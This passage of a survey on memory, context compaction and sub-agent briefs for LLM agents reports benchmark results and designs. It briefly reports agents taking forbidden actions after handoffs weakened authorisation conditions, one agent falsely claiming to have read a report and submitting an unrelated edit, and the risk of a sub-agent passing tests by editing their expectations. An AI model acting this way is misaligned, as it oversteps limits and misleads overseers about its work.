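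Memory helped GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, much more with using preferences than with recalling them. It acted on 16.3% of the preferences it remembered when it had the full history, and on 54.6% with Mem0. LangMem's separate entries also made a small model more likely to act on preferences. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit found that Mem0 loses many details, so a store of short facts can be worse for answering questions about the past but better for following a preference.

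Feng and colleagues then looked for the cause of 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first repeated the Act test with the original conversation in the prompt. If the model passed, they attributed the failure to Mem0's search. If it still failed, they gave it the preference in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy." A pass then meant that the model could not work out the preference from the conversation, and another failure meant that it ignored even a plain statement.

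| How the user had expressed the preference | Search missed it | Model didn't extract it from the conversation | Model ignored a plain statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned as a side detail | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only implied by behaviour | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All cases | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

Search failures were most common for preferences that users had stated outright. A request to plan a picnic doesn't resemble a stored allergy the way a question about allergies does. BRIDGE rarely had this problem in the original probes, because its ten blocks covered nearly the whole history. In a longer history, the login agent could fail to find the ban on local storage, or find it and treat it as background.

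In about a sixth of the cases, the model ignored the preference even when given it in plain words, and better storage or search can't fix those cases. GPT-4o mini, which gave all the answers in this analysis, is a small model from 2024, so newer models may ignore fewer preferences. Both the memory systems and full context had the lowest utilisation for health preferences, where mistakes matter most, and the next lowest for emotional preferences, although they recalled the emotional ones best.

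The tests were easier than real use in one respect, because each preference appeared in a single conversation and little else could be confused with it. The users were simulated, and the researchers told GPT-5, which judged the answers, which one came from the system with memory. When they withheld this information for 200 samples, 95% of the verdicts stayed the same.

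## Which method best recalls an agent's own past work?

An agent's record of its own work is mostly machine output. In the login project, it might contain a test log of several thousand lines, an edit that changed SESSION_TTL from 1800 to 900 seconds, the ID of the commit that saved the edit, and a second log in which a previously failing test passes. A later session may need to know which edit fixed the test or what the old setting was.

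No method is best for every question about an agent's past work. Keeping the full record in context is hard to beat while it fits in the window. A searchable copy of the original works best when the answer is an exact value. On histories too long for any window, a coding agent that searches files scores highest but takes minutes per question.

### How actions differ from conversation

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AMA-Bench* that developers built most memory systems for chat, which is a poor model for an agent's work. People repeat themselves and make small talk, so a chat summary can drop a lot of text without harm. Logs, tables and code contain more facts per line, and many of those facts can't be paraphrased. For example, a commit identifier is useless if one character is wrong.

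When an earlier edit makes a test pass, the edit and the test result may share no words, so a similarity search for one may miss the other. An action can also make earlier text outdated. For example, if the agent reads a line that sets SESSION_TTL to 1800 and then changes the value, the line in its history is no longer correct.

### Questions about a single run

AMA-Bench, from February 2026, consists of 208 records of agents at work, each with 12 manually written questions. The agents browsed websites, did research with tools, queried databases, fixed software, played games or did simulated household chores. The records average about 57,500 tokens, and the longest has nearly a million. The questions cover what happened at a certain point, which step made a later one possible, how a state changed, and what the key information was.

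With full context, GPT 5.2 answered 72.3% of questions correctly, GPT-5 mini 67.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.7%. Zhao and colleagues used a smaller reader, Qwen3-32B, to compare the memory systems.

| What Qwen3-32B read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full context, shortened where necessary | 51.8% |
| Passages found by BM25 | 34.4% |
| Passages found by embedding search | 42.3% |
| HippoRAG2 (search over a graph of extracted facts) | 44.8% |
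| MemoRAG (a global memory that guides the search) | 46.1% |
| MemGPT | 33.0% |
| A-MEM | 31.9% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% |
| AMA-Agent (Zhao and colleagues' own system) | 57.2% |

Every existing system did worse than full context, even though the researchers cut the middle out of records that exceeded Qwen3-32B's window of about 32,000 tokens. The records of database queries and software fixes fit, but those of research with tools average 289,000 tokens.

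AMA-Agent has a model read each action with the observations before and after it and write down the objects involved, their states and what caused each change. These become nodes and edges in a graph. For each question, the program fetches the five most similar nodes and asks the model whether they are enough to answer it. If not, the model follows edges to neighbouring nodes or writes a script to search and count. In a sample of 200 questions, the model followed the graph in 10% and searched by keyword in 23.5%.

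AMA-Agent's lead over full context was 9.7 points on causes and 10.6 on condensing information, but only 0.9 on plain recall. Organising the record therefore mostly helped the model connect events. AMA-Agent's score fell to 43% without the graph and to 44% without the extra search tools.

Zhao and colleagues also used a simulated grid world to measure where other systems lose information. Given the original steps that contained the answer, the reader was right 46% of the time. Given MemoryBank's stored summaries of those steps, it was right 27% of the time, and having to search for the summaries barely lowered the score further. With HippoRAG2, the reader was right 37% of the time when given the stored version of the steps, but only 21% when the system had to find them. Better search would therefore help HippoRAG2 much more than MemoryBank.

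The researchers conclude that memory design matters more than the model, because Qwen3 scored only about four points higher on average with 32 billion parameters than with 8 billion. But that comparison covers only two small models. With full context, GPT 5.2 scored 20 points higher than Qwen3-32B, partly because its 400,000-token window holds nearly every record.

Answering questions about a record also differs from using it to carry out tasks, but the ranking was similar when the same Qwen3-32B agent carried out tasks with six of these memories. In a text adventure, it completed 51.5% of tasks with AMA-Agent, 47.5% with full context, 37.5% with embedding search and 30.0% with Mem0. On database tasks, the figures were 26.2%, 23.5%, 21.4% and 15.6%, in the same order.

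### When every clue counts

AgentLongBench (January 2026), the guessing game with a hidden item, penalizes selecting only part of the record more heavily, because one missing clue can make the answer impossible to deduce. Fang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B usually did better with the whole record than with a memory system. MemoryOS, which manages memory in layers, was marginally ahead at 32,000 tokens but then declined quickly. Plain retrieval was steadier but scored clearly lower. A-MEM and Mem0 did not beat the bare model either.

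All the memory systems returned five passages per question. If an answer depends on 40 clues spread over 40 steps, five passages can't contain them all, however good the search ranking is.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how much text a model must read to gather the evidence for one question. They measured this in GPT-4.1's 128,000-token records. In the short format, each tool result lists only the items that match every condition. In the long format, each result has a full list for each condition, so the record has fewer but much denser steps.

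| Format of tool results | Where the answer is | Text to read for one question | GPT-4.1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 tokens | 47.3% |
| Short | Tool results | 3,041 tokens | 36.0% |
| Long | Feedback on guesses | 536 tokens | 68.2% |
| Long | Tool results | 11,440 tokens | 25.3% |

Accuracy ranged from 25% to 68% across the four rows, even though total length was the same. Four rows can only suggest a pattern, but this one fits the earlier evidence that competing text lowers accuracy more than length alone does.

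Models in the game also relied heavily on familiar names. The items were Pokémon, and GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% on shorter records when asked to find the one item that met all the conditions. When all names and attributes were replaced with codes, nearly every model scored close to zero. Scores on public projects may therefore overstate how well an agent can track its own work in a company's private code.

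### Histories of 100 million tokens

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether memory can turn the records an agent accumulates over months of work in one place into the knowledge of an experienced colleague. The benchmark has 451 questions about customised websites, including an online shop, a forum and a business-services platform. The questions cover page layouts, the effects of actions, the steps of common tasks, recurring traps, and assumptions that hold elsewhere but not on these sites. The smaller of its two histories has 100 runs by web agents and about 25 million tokens, and the larger has about 500 runs and 115 million tokens. Many answers appear only in runs that failed.

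The runs are too large to fit in the context window, so each system stores them and then returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence for each question. In every case, Qwen3.5-9B reads the evidence and answers.

| Memory | 25 million tokens | 115 million tokens | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | – |
| Embedding search over slices of the runs | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 s |
| The same, plus notes on each run | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 s |
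| AgentRunbook-R (searches slices, events and notes) | 58.6% | 57.0% | about 26 s |
| Codex, searching the runs as files | 69.9% | 68.7% | about 180 s |
| AgentRunbook-C (Codex with instructions, an overview and search scripts) | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 s |

Wu and colleagues developed both AgentRunbook systems themselves. AgentRunbook-C's lead over plain Codex was statistically significant on the smaller history but not on the larger one, and plain Codex did better on questions about traps. The gap between Codex and the search pipelines was larger, but they also used different models. Codex gathered evidence using GPT-5.4 mini at its highest reasoning setting, while the pipelines used Qwen3.5-9B. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much of Codex's 11-point lead on each history comes from searching files and how much from a stronger model.

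Removing parts of AgentRunbook-R shows which kind of storage helps with which kind of question. Without the original slices, accuracy on page layouts in the larger history dropped from 63.0% to 23.3%. Without the notes, accuracy on the steps of common tasks dropped from 47.2% to 39.6%. In conversation memory, too, notes on whole sessions preserved procedures that extracted facts missed.

Even perfect selection leaves room for error. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B only the runs that contained the answer, it got 59.6% of the questions right, because those runs were still long and sometimes exceeded its window. With only the relevant steps and some notes, it got 82.5%. (Both figures leave out the questions built on false assumptions.)

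### A summary plus an untouched log

The original text has repeatedly proved valuable, so a simple design is to keep all of it and let the agent search it. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, built GrepMem on this idea in November. The agent compacts its history into a summary as usual, but the program also adds every message and tool result to a plain-text log that is never shortened. After the first compaction, the agent gets a tool that searches the log for a pattern. GrepMem has no embedding model, index or separate note-writer.

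In the login project, the agent could search for `SESSION_TTL = \d+` and get every line where the setting appeared with a number, oldest first, with the step each line came from. The tool returns ten matches at a time by default, each with a line of text on either side, or it can return only the count. The agent can use the summary to see where it is in the task and the log to find what is missing from the summary.

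The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B separately with each of five strategies, using the same tasks and reinforcement learning method. The context window was 32,768 tokens, so the agent had to compact often. The table shows scores after training, as percentages.

| Strategy | Three research questions at once | AMA-Bench, record kept as a searchable file | AMA-Bench, record read once | Exact values | Service logs |
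|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything and stop when full | 0.2 | 38.3 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tool-result clearing | 34.8 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 20.7 | 6.6 |
| Summary only | 38.1 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 13.9 | 6.6 |
| MemGPT-style memory | 39.9 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| GrepMem | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 97.4 | 95.3 |

The last two columns come from ContextBench, a recall test unrelated to the code-search benchmark of the same name cited earlier. An agent reads a stream of 33,000 to 968,000 tokens of stored values or service logs before receiving 24 questions about it. GrepMem answered 95% to 97% of them correctly, while summaries and tool-result clearing never exceeded 21%.

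On the research task, the agent received three hard questions together and had to keep its findings on each while it worked on the others. GrepMem beat the trained summariser by 8.8 points while processing only 6% more tokens. Both methods averaged 25 to 27 compactions per session.

### How far does exact recall favour a log?

Summaries are almost certain to fail on ContextBench. Each stored value ends in a string of random characters that the answer must reproduce, and nothing in the stream indicates which values will be tested. The longest stream has 16,000 values, so a summary with room for 200 would contain the right one 1.25% of the time if the tested values were chosen at random. A log search can find the value using only the name given in the question.

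MemGPT's scores support this reading, since it also keeps every message searchable and did slightly better than GrepMem on exact values. It fell behind on service logs, where some questions ask how many entries meet a condition. Its search finds whole messages that contain a fixed string, while GrepMem's can match a pattern and count single lines, which probably explains most of the gap. GrepMem used 29% as many tokens as MemGPT on the two tasks. The two designs differ mainly in their search tools, and the large gap in the table is between methods that keep the original text and methods that don't.

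About 15% of the training tasks were streams of the same kind, which helped somewhat. Before training, GrepMem scored 93.9% on exact values and 75.0% on service logs, so its advantage on exact values came almost entirely from its design.

GrepMem's 8.8-point lead on research is less reliable. Before training, the summariser scored 45.2% on that task and GrepMem 40.9%. Training raised GrepMem's score by 6 points and lowered the summariser's by 7.1, so trained GrepMem finished only 1.7 points above the untrained summariser. Scores also moved by several points between checkpoints. At the checkpoint before the one in the table, the summariser scored 42.9%, which would have cut GrepMem's lead to 4 points.

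AMA-Bench is the better guide to ordinary questions about past work, and the log barely helped on it. When the agent read each record once and answered afterwards, all strategies except the one that stops when the window is full scored within 1.2 points of each other. GrepMem scored 0.9 points higher than the summariser, but it made about 19 searches per record and processed 2.3 times as many tokens. Two-thirds of the records fit in the window, so there was little to recover. On the longer ones, GrepMem led the summariser by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that many of the questions concern causes and changes of state, which a summary can preserve.

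A login agent needs both a summary and a searchable log of its past work. It can use the summary to answer "Why did we drop the first approach?" and the log to answer "What was the exact error on the failed deployment?" Storing text takes few resources and the agent needs to search only when something is missing, so the main drawback of adding a log is wasted searches. The evidence that an agent can be trained to search well comes from one small model with a small context window.

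### Making lost text easy to find

Pattern search is poorly suited to requests such as listing all design decisions so far, because there is no single string to look for, as Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) point out in *LCM*. Their Lossless Context Management also stores every message unchanged, but adds a hierarchy of summaries, and summarises older summaries again as the session grows. The program, not the model, attaches the identifiers of the original messages to each summary, so a mistake in summarising can't break the link to them.

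The agent can read the top-level summary, see, for example, that one part covers login tokens, and look there. Opening a summary could fill the context window with old text, so only sub-agents may do it, and they return just the relevant findings. The agent can also search all stored messages by pattern, with results grouped by the summary that covers them.

Ehrlich and Blackman tested the design in Volt, their company's coding agent. On OOLONG, a benchmark of computing totals over long lists, Volt scored 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3, both running Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute Volt's lead to a different feature, which sends each item in a list to a separate model call and collects the answers. The test involved no recall of earlier work, so it doesn't show whether an agent recalls more with the hierarchy than with a plain log.

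*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* describes a design in which a program selects what to restore, so the agent doesn't have to search. The program keeps the full history as blocks, such as a tool call with its result. While the model works, the program records how much attention the model pays to each earlier block and which blocks it uses when writing others. When the user sends a new request, the program ranks blocks by past attention and by the names they share with the request. It always keeps the user's messages and the latest edit to each file, then adds blocks that the selected ones depended on.

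On a set of software tasks with a simulated user, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 28.5 with this method, 24.4 with its full history and 28.7 with summaries. The method's main advantage was speed, since selection took 0.02 seconds and writing a summary took 7.67, but it sent about three times as much history as the summaries did. In 70% of the transitions between user requests, the program restored at least one block it had left out. Most commercial interfaces don't expose the model's attention, but a tiny Qwen3 model that reread the same text worked as a substitute with no measurable loss.

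Two failures from an early version, which ranked blocks by score alone, show that having tools to recover dropped context isn't enough. In one, the program dropped the user's task, which was to analyse a bug report without changing any code. The agent said it had read the report, invented a different bug, spent about 20 steps looking for files that did not exist, and submitted an unrelated edit. In the other, the program dropped the record of the agent's own fix but kept its earlier analysis of the faulty code. The agent found the repaired code, concluded that someone had already fixed the problem, and repeated this until the session ended. In both cases, the agent could have recovered the missing facts with its ordinary tools, but nothing in its context indicated that anything was missing.

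GrepMem reduces this risk by adding a sentence after each summary stating that the raw history is searchable. LCM goes further because its identifiers mark which part of the history each summary replaces.

### The present state instead of the history

Complete recall can still leave an agent confused about what is true now. A search for SESSION_TTL returns 1800, 900 and perhaps a proposal for 600, all accurate records of what the agent once read. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, argue that an agent should maintain an explicit estimate of the current state, which they call a belief. The idea comes from decision theory, where a belief is the probability of each possible state s of the world, given the history h so far:

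b(s) = P(s | h).

In principle, an agent with the correct belief, meaning a probability distribution over the possible states of its environment, needs nothing else from its history to choose the best action. A language model can't calculate that distribution for a software project, so the PoS system has it write a structured description of the relevant objects, their states and how they relate, with sources and a confidence for each entry. The description also lists what the agent still has to find out and do.

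After every action, the agent proposes an update, and a separate model call checks it against the evidence and for contradictions. If the description of a simulated kitchen has the microwave both open and closed, the agent can't tell whether to open the door. PoS also watches for an agent that keeps acting without getting anywhere. Over a window of recent steps, it computes

H = 1 − P · max(S, R),

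where P is the share of open items that stayed open, S is the share of steps without progress and R measures how often the same state recurred. It does this separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses the lower result. If three of four items stayed open, 80% of the steps made no progress and R is 0.5, H is 1 − 0.75 · 0.8 = 0.4. When H falls to a set threshold, the program restricts the next action, for example by ruling out the move that keeps repeating.

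Luo and colleagues compared PoS with the raw history and with four methods that compress or organise it. The table shows the share of tasks solved or cases diagnosed correctly.

| Model | Context | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Long office-style tasks (LOCA-Bench) | Software failures (RCA-100) | Medical cases (ClinDiag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Raw history | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
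| | Best of the four other methods | 72.4% | 52.6% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| | PoS | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw history | 93.3% | 62.9% | 32.0% | 46.9% |
| | Best of the four other methods | 95.5% | 65.9% | 40.8% | 46.2% |
| | PoS | 97.0% | 70.9% | 49.5% | 52.2% |

PoS also came first on all four benchmarks with a third model, Kimi-K3. The other methods were less dependable. PACE, for example, scored 26 points below the raw history on LOCA-Bench with Qwen3.7-Plus.

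Writing down the state accounts for only part of PoS's gain. Without the consistency check, Qwen3.7-Plus dropped to 73.9% on household tasks and to 44.6% on LOCA-Bench, where it scored about the same with the raw history. The checks also add so much processing that PoS used 1.8 million tokens per case on software failures, five times as many as the raw-history agent, although its acting agent used 21% fewer than that agent. Luo and colleagues don't report how the raw-history agent would do with a similar token budget, for instance if it could make several attempts and compare them, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

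The four benchmarks measure whether an agent finishes its task, and none tests recall of past work. A state description that lists SESSION_TTL as 900 seconds gives the login agent what it needs to write new code. But if a customer reports that sessions lasted half an hour last spring, the agent needs the old value and the edit that replaced it, which the current description may no longer contain.

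## What should a sub-agent be told when it is called?

An agent can search its own record for an old value, but a new sub-agent has only what its parent and the surrounding program put in its first call. Suppose the login agent has built up a history of 100,000 tokens. It has found that SESSION_TTL controls the length of sessions, dropped an early theory that the browser was deleting the cookie, and read the ban on keeping login tokens in local storage. It is about to call five sub-agents to update five parts of the application.

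The best default is a written brief that states the task, the relevant findings and constraints, and where to look up the rest. Selected context of this kind has worked better in most tests so far than a bare instruction or the parent agent's full history. The tests are small, though, and the parent can leave out a detail the sub-agent needs.

### How a sub-agent differs from a model serving a user

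A sub-agent's situation differs in several ways from that of a model answering a user's questions, but only some of the effects of these differences have been measured.

| Difference | What follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The task exists in writing before the sub-agent starts | A program can select text for that task | Measured on documents: ignoring the question cost one compression method 22 to 31 points |
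| It usually works on one task and then stops | It has few calls over which to recover the cost of preparing its context | Arithmetic |
| It may be unable to ask back | It has to guess what the brief omits | Argued |
| It can often open files | The parent can send a path instead of the contents | Measured with one small model |
| It may run on a smaller model | Outdated text misleads it more easily | Measured on models with up to 14 billion parameters |
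| It lacks the parent's findings and constraints more than the user's personal preferences | The brief should put findings and constraints first | Argued: studies document such losses but don't compare them with lost preferences |

Programs differ in how much a sub-agent can ask questions once it has started. In Claude Code, forks are the only sub-agents that have the tool for questioning the user. Some sub-agents can message the main agent, and the parent can send corrections while they work. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a setup in which the parent receives nothing until the sub-agent finishes, often after dozens of steps, so a gap in the brief can waste the whole run.

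Retrieval works well for anything in the project's files, especially if the brief gives the sub-agent names to search for, such as SESSION_TTL. But it can't find what the parent agent worked out for itself unless the parent wrote it in those files.

Compressing history for a sub-agent is easier than compacting it for an agent's own later steps, because the parent already knows the sub-agent's task and keeps the original history. The parent can also shorten the same history differently for each task.

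Persistent memory matters less for a single short task, because the sub-agent has little to save and may never run again. It mostly needs the rules in the parent's memory, which the parent can copy into the brief. BRIDGE's reader followed rules far more often when the program listed them at the top of the prompt, which suggests that a brief should state the ban on local storage as an instruction, not as background. Memory matters more for a specialist that a team calls repeatedly, such as a code reviewer. Claude Code can give such a sub-agent its own notes folder, for one project or for all of the user's projects. These three points are inferences from experiments on other readers, not on sub-agents.

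### Five ways to pass context

| Method | What the sub-agent receives besides its task | Who selects |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | Nothing from the parent's history | Nobody |
| Fork | The parent's full history | Nobody |
| Written brief | Findings and constraints in the parent's words | The parent |
| Pointers | File paths, or a variable that holds the history | The sub-agent, as it works |
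| Shared internal state | Part of the parent's history as KV vectors | A program, by attention scores |

A developer can combine these methods, for example with a brief that names files to open. Anthropic's documentation describes what fresh sub-agents and forks receive now:

| | Fresh sub-agent | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's conversation | No | All of it so far |
| System prompt | Its own | The parent's |
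| Tools | Those its definition allows, minus a few | The parent's |
| Project's instruction files | Usually | Yes, with the inherited context |
| Main session's saved notes | No | Yes, with the inherited context |
| Snapshot of the code repository's status | Usually | Yes, with the inherited context |
| Model | The parent's by default, or another one | The parent's |
| Prompt cache | Separate | Shared with the parent |

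Two built-in sub-agents, Explore and Plan, skip the instruction files and the repository snapshot, which keeps research fast and cheap. Anthropic reasons that the main agent still has the project's rules when it reads their results. If a rule must reach the sub-agent, the user should restate it when asking Claude to delegate. For example, a sub-agent that designs the "remember me" checkbox needs to know about the ban on local storage, but an Explore agent that only searches for session code doesn't.

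Claude Code now lets the model start forks on its own by default, but a developer can turn this off. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) shows from Codex's code that it can also fork, by copying the parent's history into the new agent. A parent can also resume a sub-agent that has already worked on a subject. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lets its parent agent choose at each step whether to start a fresh sub-agent with new advice or continue an earlier one from its exact context.

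### Nothing, everything or a selection

The most direct comparison comes from *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In this system, the parent never acts on the environment. It can only create a sub-agent or finish the task. For each sub-agent, it specifies an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. The parent selects the context from earlier work, such as results and clues from previous attempts.

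In February 2026, the researchers took 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of real-world tasks that involve searching the web and processing files. They changed only the context field and kept the sub-agents' model, tools and system prompt the same. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Context passed to the sub-agent | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Reported average |
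|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the instruction | 89.5% | 81.5% | 75.0% | 86% |
| Everything the parent had | 94.7% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 84% |
| The parent's selection | 100% | 88.9% | 75.0% | 96% |

The reported averages don't match the scores by level. Those scores are possible only if the levels had 19, 27 and 4 questions, which gives 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%. The selection therefore scored four questions higher. Even if the results differed on only those four questions, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The selection plausibly helps, but the test can't establish by how much.

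Ruan and colleagues attribute the result to sub-agents with no context missing clues from earlier steps, while those given the full context received irrelevant material. The quality of the selection depends on the parent, however. On all 165 questions, the system scored 80.0% with Gemini 3 Flash as the parent and 57.0% with the small Qwen3-8B, although Gemini 3 Flash ran the sub-agents in both cases. Training Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 examples of Gemini's delegation raised its score to 68.5%. The parent also divides up the work and picks the tools, so the brief accounts for only part of the gap between the two parents.

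A later test also found that selection is best, and it shows when full inheritance does harm. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave every sub-agent enough evidence to solve its task unaided, for example by adding up a list of items. A "fresh" sub-agent received only this evidence. A "curated" one received the evidence and a correct conclusion from earlier work. A "full" one received both, plus up to 32 copies of an earlier conclusion that the correct one had replaced. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, where guessing would score 25%.

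| Model | Fresh | Curated | Full, with 32 outdated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 100% | 100% |

For Qwen3-1.7B, inheriting the full history was worse than starting with no help. The three larger models did far better with the full history than with no help, and almost as well as with the curated version. Replacing the outdated copies with neutral filler did no harm, so length was not the cause. On two sets of questions built from real documents, the curated version beat the full history by 10.4 and 6.8 points on average.

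In another test, which used a real fork, a parent model drew a conclusion from part of the data, corrected it after seeing the rest, and passed its own notes to a child. Qwen3-1.7B again did worse with these notes than with a fresh start, even when the outdated note appeared only once. The 4B and 8B models showed no significant change.

The larger models succeeded by comparing the outdated note with the corrected one. When the researchers removed the correction, all four models followed the outdated conclusion in 69% to 97% of cases. The main danger of selecting what to pass on is omitting such a correction. If the login agent's brief includes the theory about the deleted cookie but omits the finding that refuted it, the sub-agent may do worse than a fork that has both. Hu and Ramachandran's curated notes were always right because the researchers chose them, so a parent agent could at best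 match the scores achieved with those notes.

Inherited conclusions are also a problem when a sub-agent checks the parent's work. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh sub-agent for reviews because it doesn't inherit the main conversation's assumptions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says a fork is right for continuing a line of reasoning but wrong for checking it. It adds that a fresh sub-agent isn't necessarily independent. A brief such as "I fixed the expiry bug in the settings file, please confirm" passes on the parent's diagnosis, while "sessions should end after 15 minutes, find any case where they don't" leaves the reviewer free to find another cause. Both guides argue for this advice without measuring its effect, although the small models' trust in outdated notes is consistent with it.

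### What goes missing in a brief

A parent agent writing a brief tends to describe details that it should copy. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents, and its coding sub-agent sees only what the parent writes in two free-text fields. The delegation instructions call for clear descriptions and relevant context but don't require the parent to copy the interface word for word. In one case, the program the sub-agent was building had to read a contract from a field called `file_data`, but the parent described the document as whatever was in the input. The sub-agent guessed three other field names, so the finished program never received the contract.

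The benchmark sorts such failures into three causes. In a hand-off loss, the parent had the field name but didn't include it in any call. In an elicitation gap, the parent never obtained the name. In an implementation error, the sub-agent had the name and still got it wrong. A better brief can fix only the hand-off loss.

A brief can mention a constraint but no longer present it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studied workflow conditions that block an action, such as a missing authorisation. When the next agent received the recorded state directly, every condition stayed intact and no agent took a forbidden action. When the handoff reworded the state, conditions weakened in all five groups of tests. A missing authorisation might become an optional check, and an expired exception might become a precedent for going ahead. One kind of rewording disabled 76.7% of the conditions,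 and agents then took forbidden actions in 60.8% of cases.

Repeated delegation makes the losses worse. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano through StuLife, a simulated year at a university with 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. Whenever the agent's context window filled up, it called a sub-agent to take over all the remaining work. In one version, each agent was told to copy its instructions exactly into the next agent's prompt. The instructions also told it to keep its own record and search it before exams. After several handovers, both of these instructions had disappeared or become vague, and in nearly every run the agent eventually stopped keeping a record.

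### Pointers instead of copies

The other version of that agent, called JAZ, avoided copying. Its agents write Python code in which their instructions and full history are variables. An agent could pass the whole history to a sub-agent by naming the variable, along with a summary and the next steps. The sub-agent then searched the history with code, so most of the text never entered its context window.

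On the 207 graded tasks that depended on information from more than 50 tasks earlier, agents that passed the history by reference solved 72.5%, and agents that copied by hand solved 38.5%. A memory system based on MemGPT solved 61.5% to 66.6%, at three to six times the cost of passing by reference. One exam question depended on a lecture from 291 tasks earlier. In the run that Li and colleagues describe, the work had been handed off 65 times by the time the agent reached the question, but the agent searched the full history for the names in the question and answered correctly.

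This test used a small model, which probably copies less reliably than a large one, and its sub-agents took over an entire job rather than a small part of one. Still, a program copies text without error, so there is little reason to have a model retype a long rule or a list of field names. The login agent can put the token storage rules in a file and name that file in all five briefs.

Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, describe a project that combined briefs with files. Its agents translated proofs from theoretical physics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. The sub-agents had no access to the parent's conversation. For each one, the parent set four things:

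- the task instructions
- background notes from the project's memory, such as a style guide
- the files it could edit and the files it should read
- an expensive or a cheaper model, depending on the task

The background notes could include statements already known to be false, with counterexamples, and a memo from a cheaper "scout" agent that had searched the Lean library for useful results before a stronger model attempted the proof. Both kinds of note keep the next sub-agent from having to repeat earlier work. According to Lu and colleagues, agents without the memory would have investigated each dead end from scratch.

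Even detailed briefs did not guarantee that the agents worked on the right problem. Early on, the agents added an assumption that made the main theorem easier to prove but much narrower. The proof was correct, so the computer's check didn't catch the problem. A person reviewing the project's plan found it only after many later results depended on the assumption. In the login project, a sub-agent could likewise make all the tests pass by changing what they expect, so the brief should state the purpose of the task as well as the test for success. The theorem project is an example of good practice, but it didn't compare different kinds of brief.

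Pointers can also reduce cost, because the sub-agent loads a finding only when it needs it. Suppose the sub-agent makes 20 calls and cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. A finding of 5,000 tokens that the parent includes at the start costs as much as 5,000 + 19 · 500 = 14,500 full-price tokens. If the sub-agent fetches it just before its 15th call, the finding costs 5,000 + 5 · 500 = 7,500, plus a little for the request. If the sub-agent never fetches it, the finding costs nothing. The drawback, as with any search, is that the sub-agent has to recognise that it needs the finding.

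### When a short brief is enough

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, offer a way to judge how much a brief has to carry. They treat an agent's run as a graph in which each step is a point. A later step t depends on an earlier step i if removing i from the history H makes the action at t clearly worse:

Q(action at t | H without i) < Q(action at t | H) − δ,

where Q is the expected result of the action and δ is a threshold. Some of these dependencies are "bridges", meaning that the graph falls into two separate parts without them. The work on the far side of a bridge needs only one thing from the near side, so a short brief can supply it.

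In the login project, a parent could delegate the help page update in two sentences, because the update depends on a single finding, that sessions now last 15 minutes. The parent should probably fork or keep the work to itself when investigating why some sessions last longer, because that depends on a dozen earlier observations, each of which changes the meaning of the others.

The researchers' system, SAIGE, starts a sub-agent only where it predicts a bridge, and its agents look up one another's results as needed. The table compares it with a single agent and with the best of three general methods for dividing work among agents, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

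| Benchmark | Single agent | Best general method | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole code project) | 48.7 | 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |

Delegation lowered scores on the two benchmarks where each step builds closely on earlier ones, and raised them on the other two. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern. SAIGE both chooses where to delegate and fetches results on demand, so these scores don't show how much each contributed.

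Other tests also found that delegation often isn't worthwhile. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) gave sub-agents independent web searches, which should suit them, and found no consistent gain in accuracy over a single agent. *MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 166 office tasks. Delegation generally raised the cost. It improved results for most of the open-weight models but worsened them for the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Sub-agents with a specialised role and prompt worked better than general ones, which suggests that some of what a sub-agent needs belongs in its standing instructions, so the parent doesn't have to write it each time.

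### Compacting the parent's history for a worker

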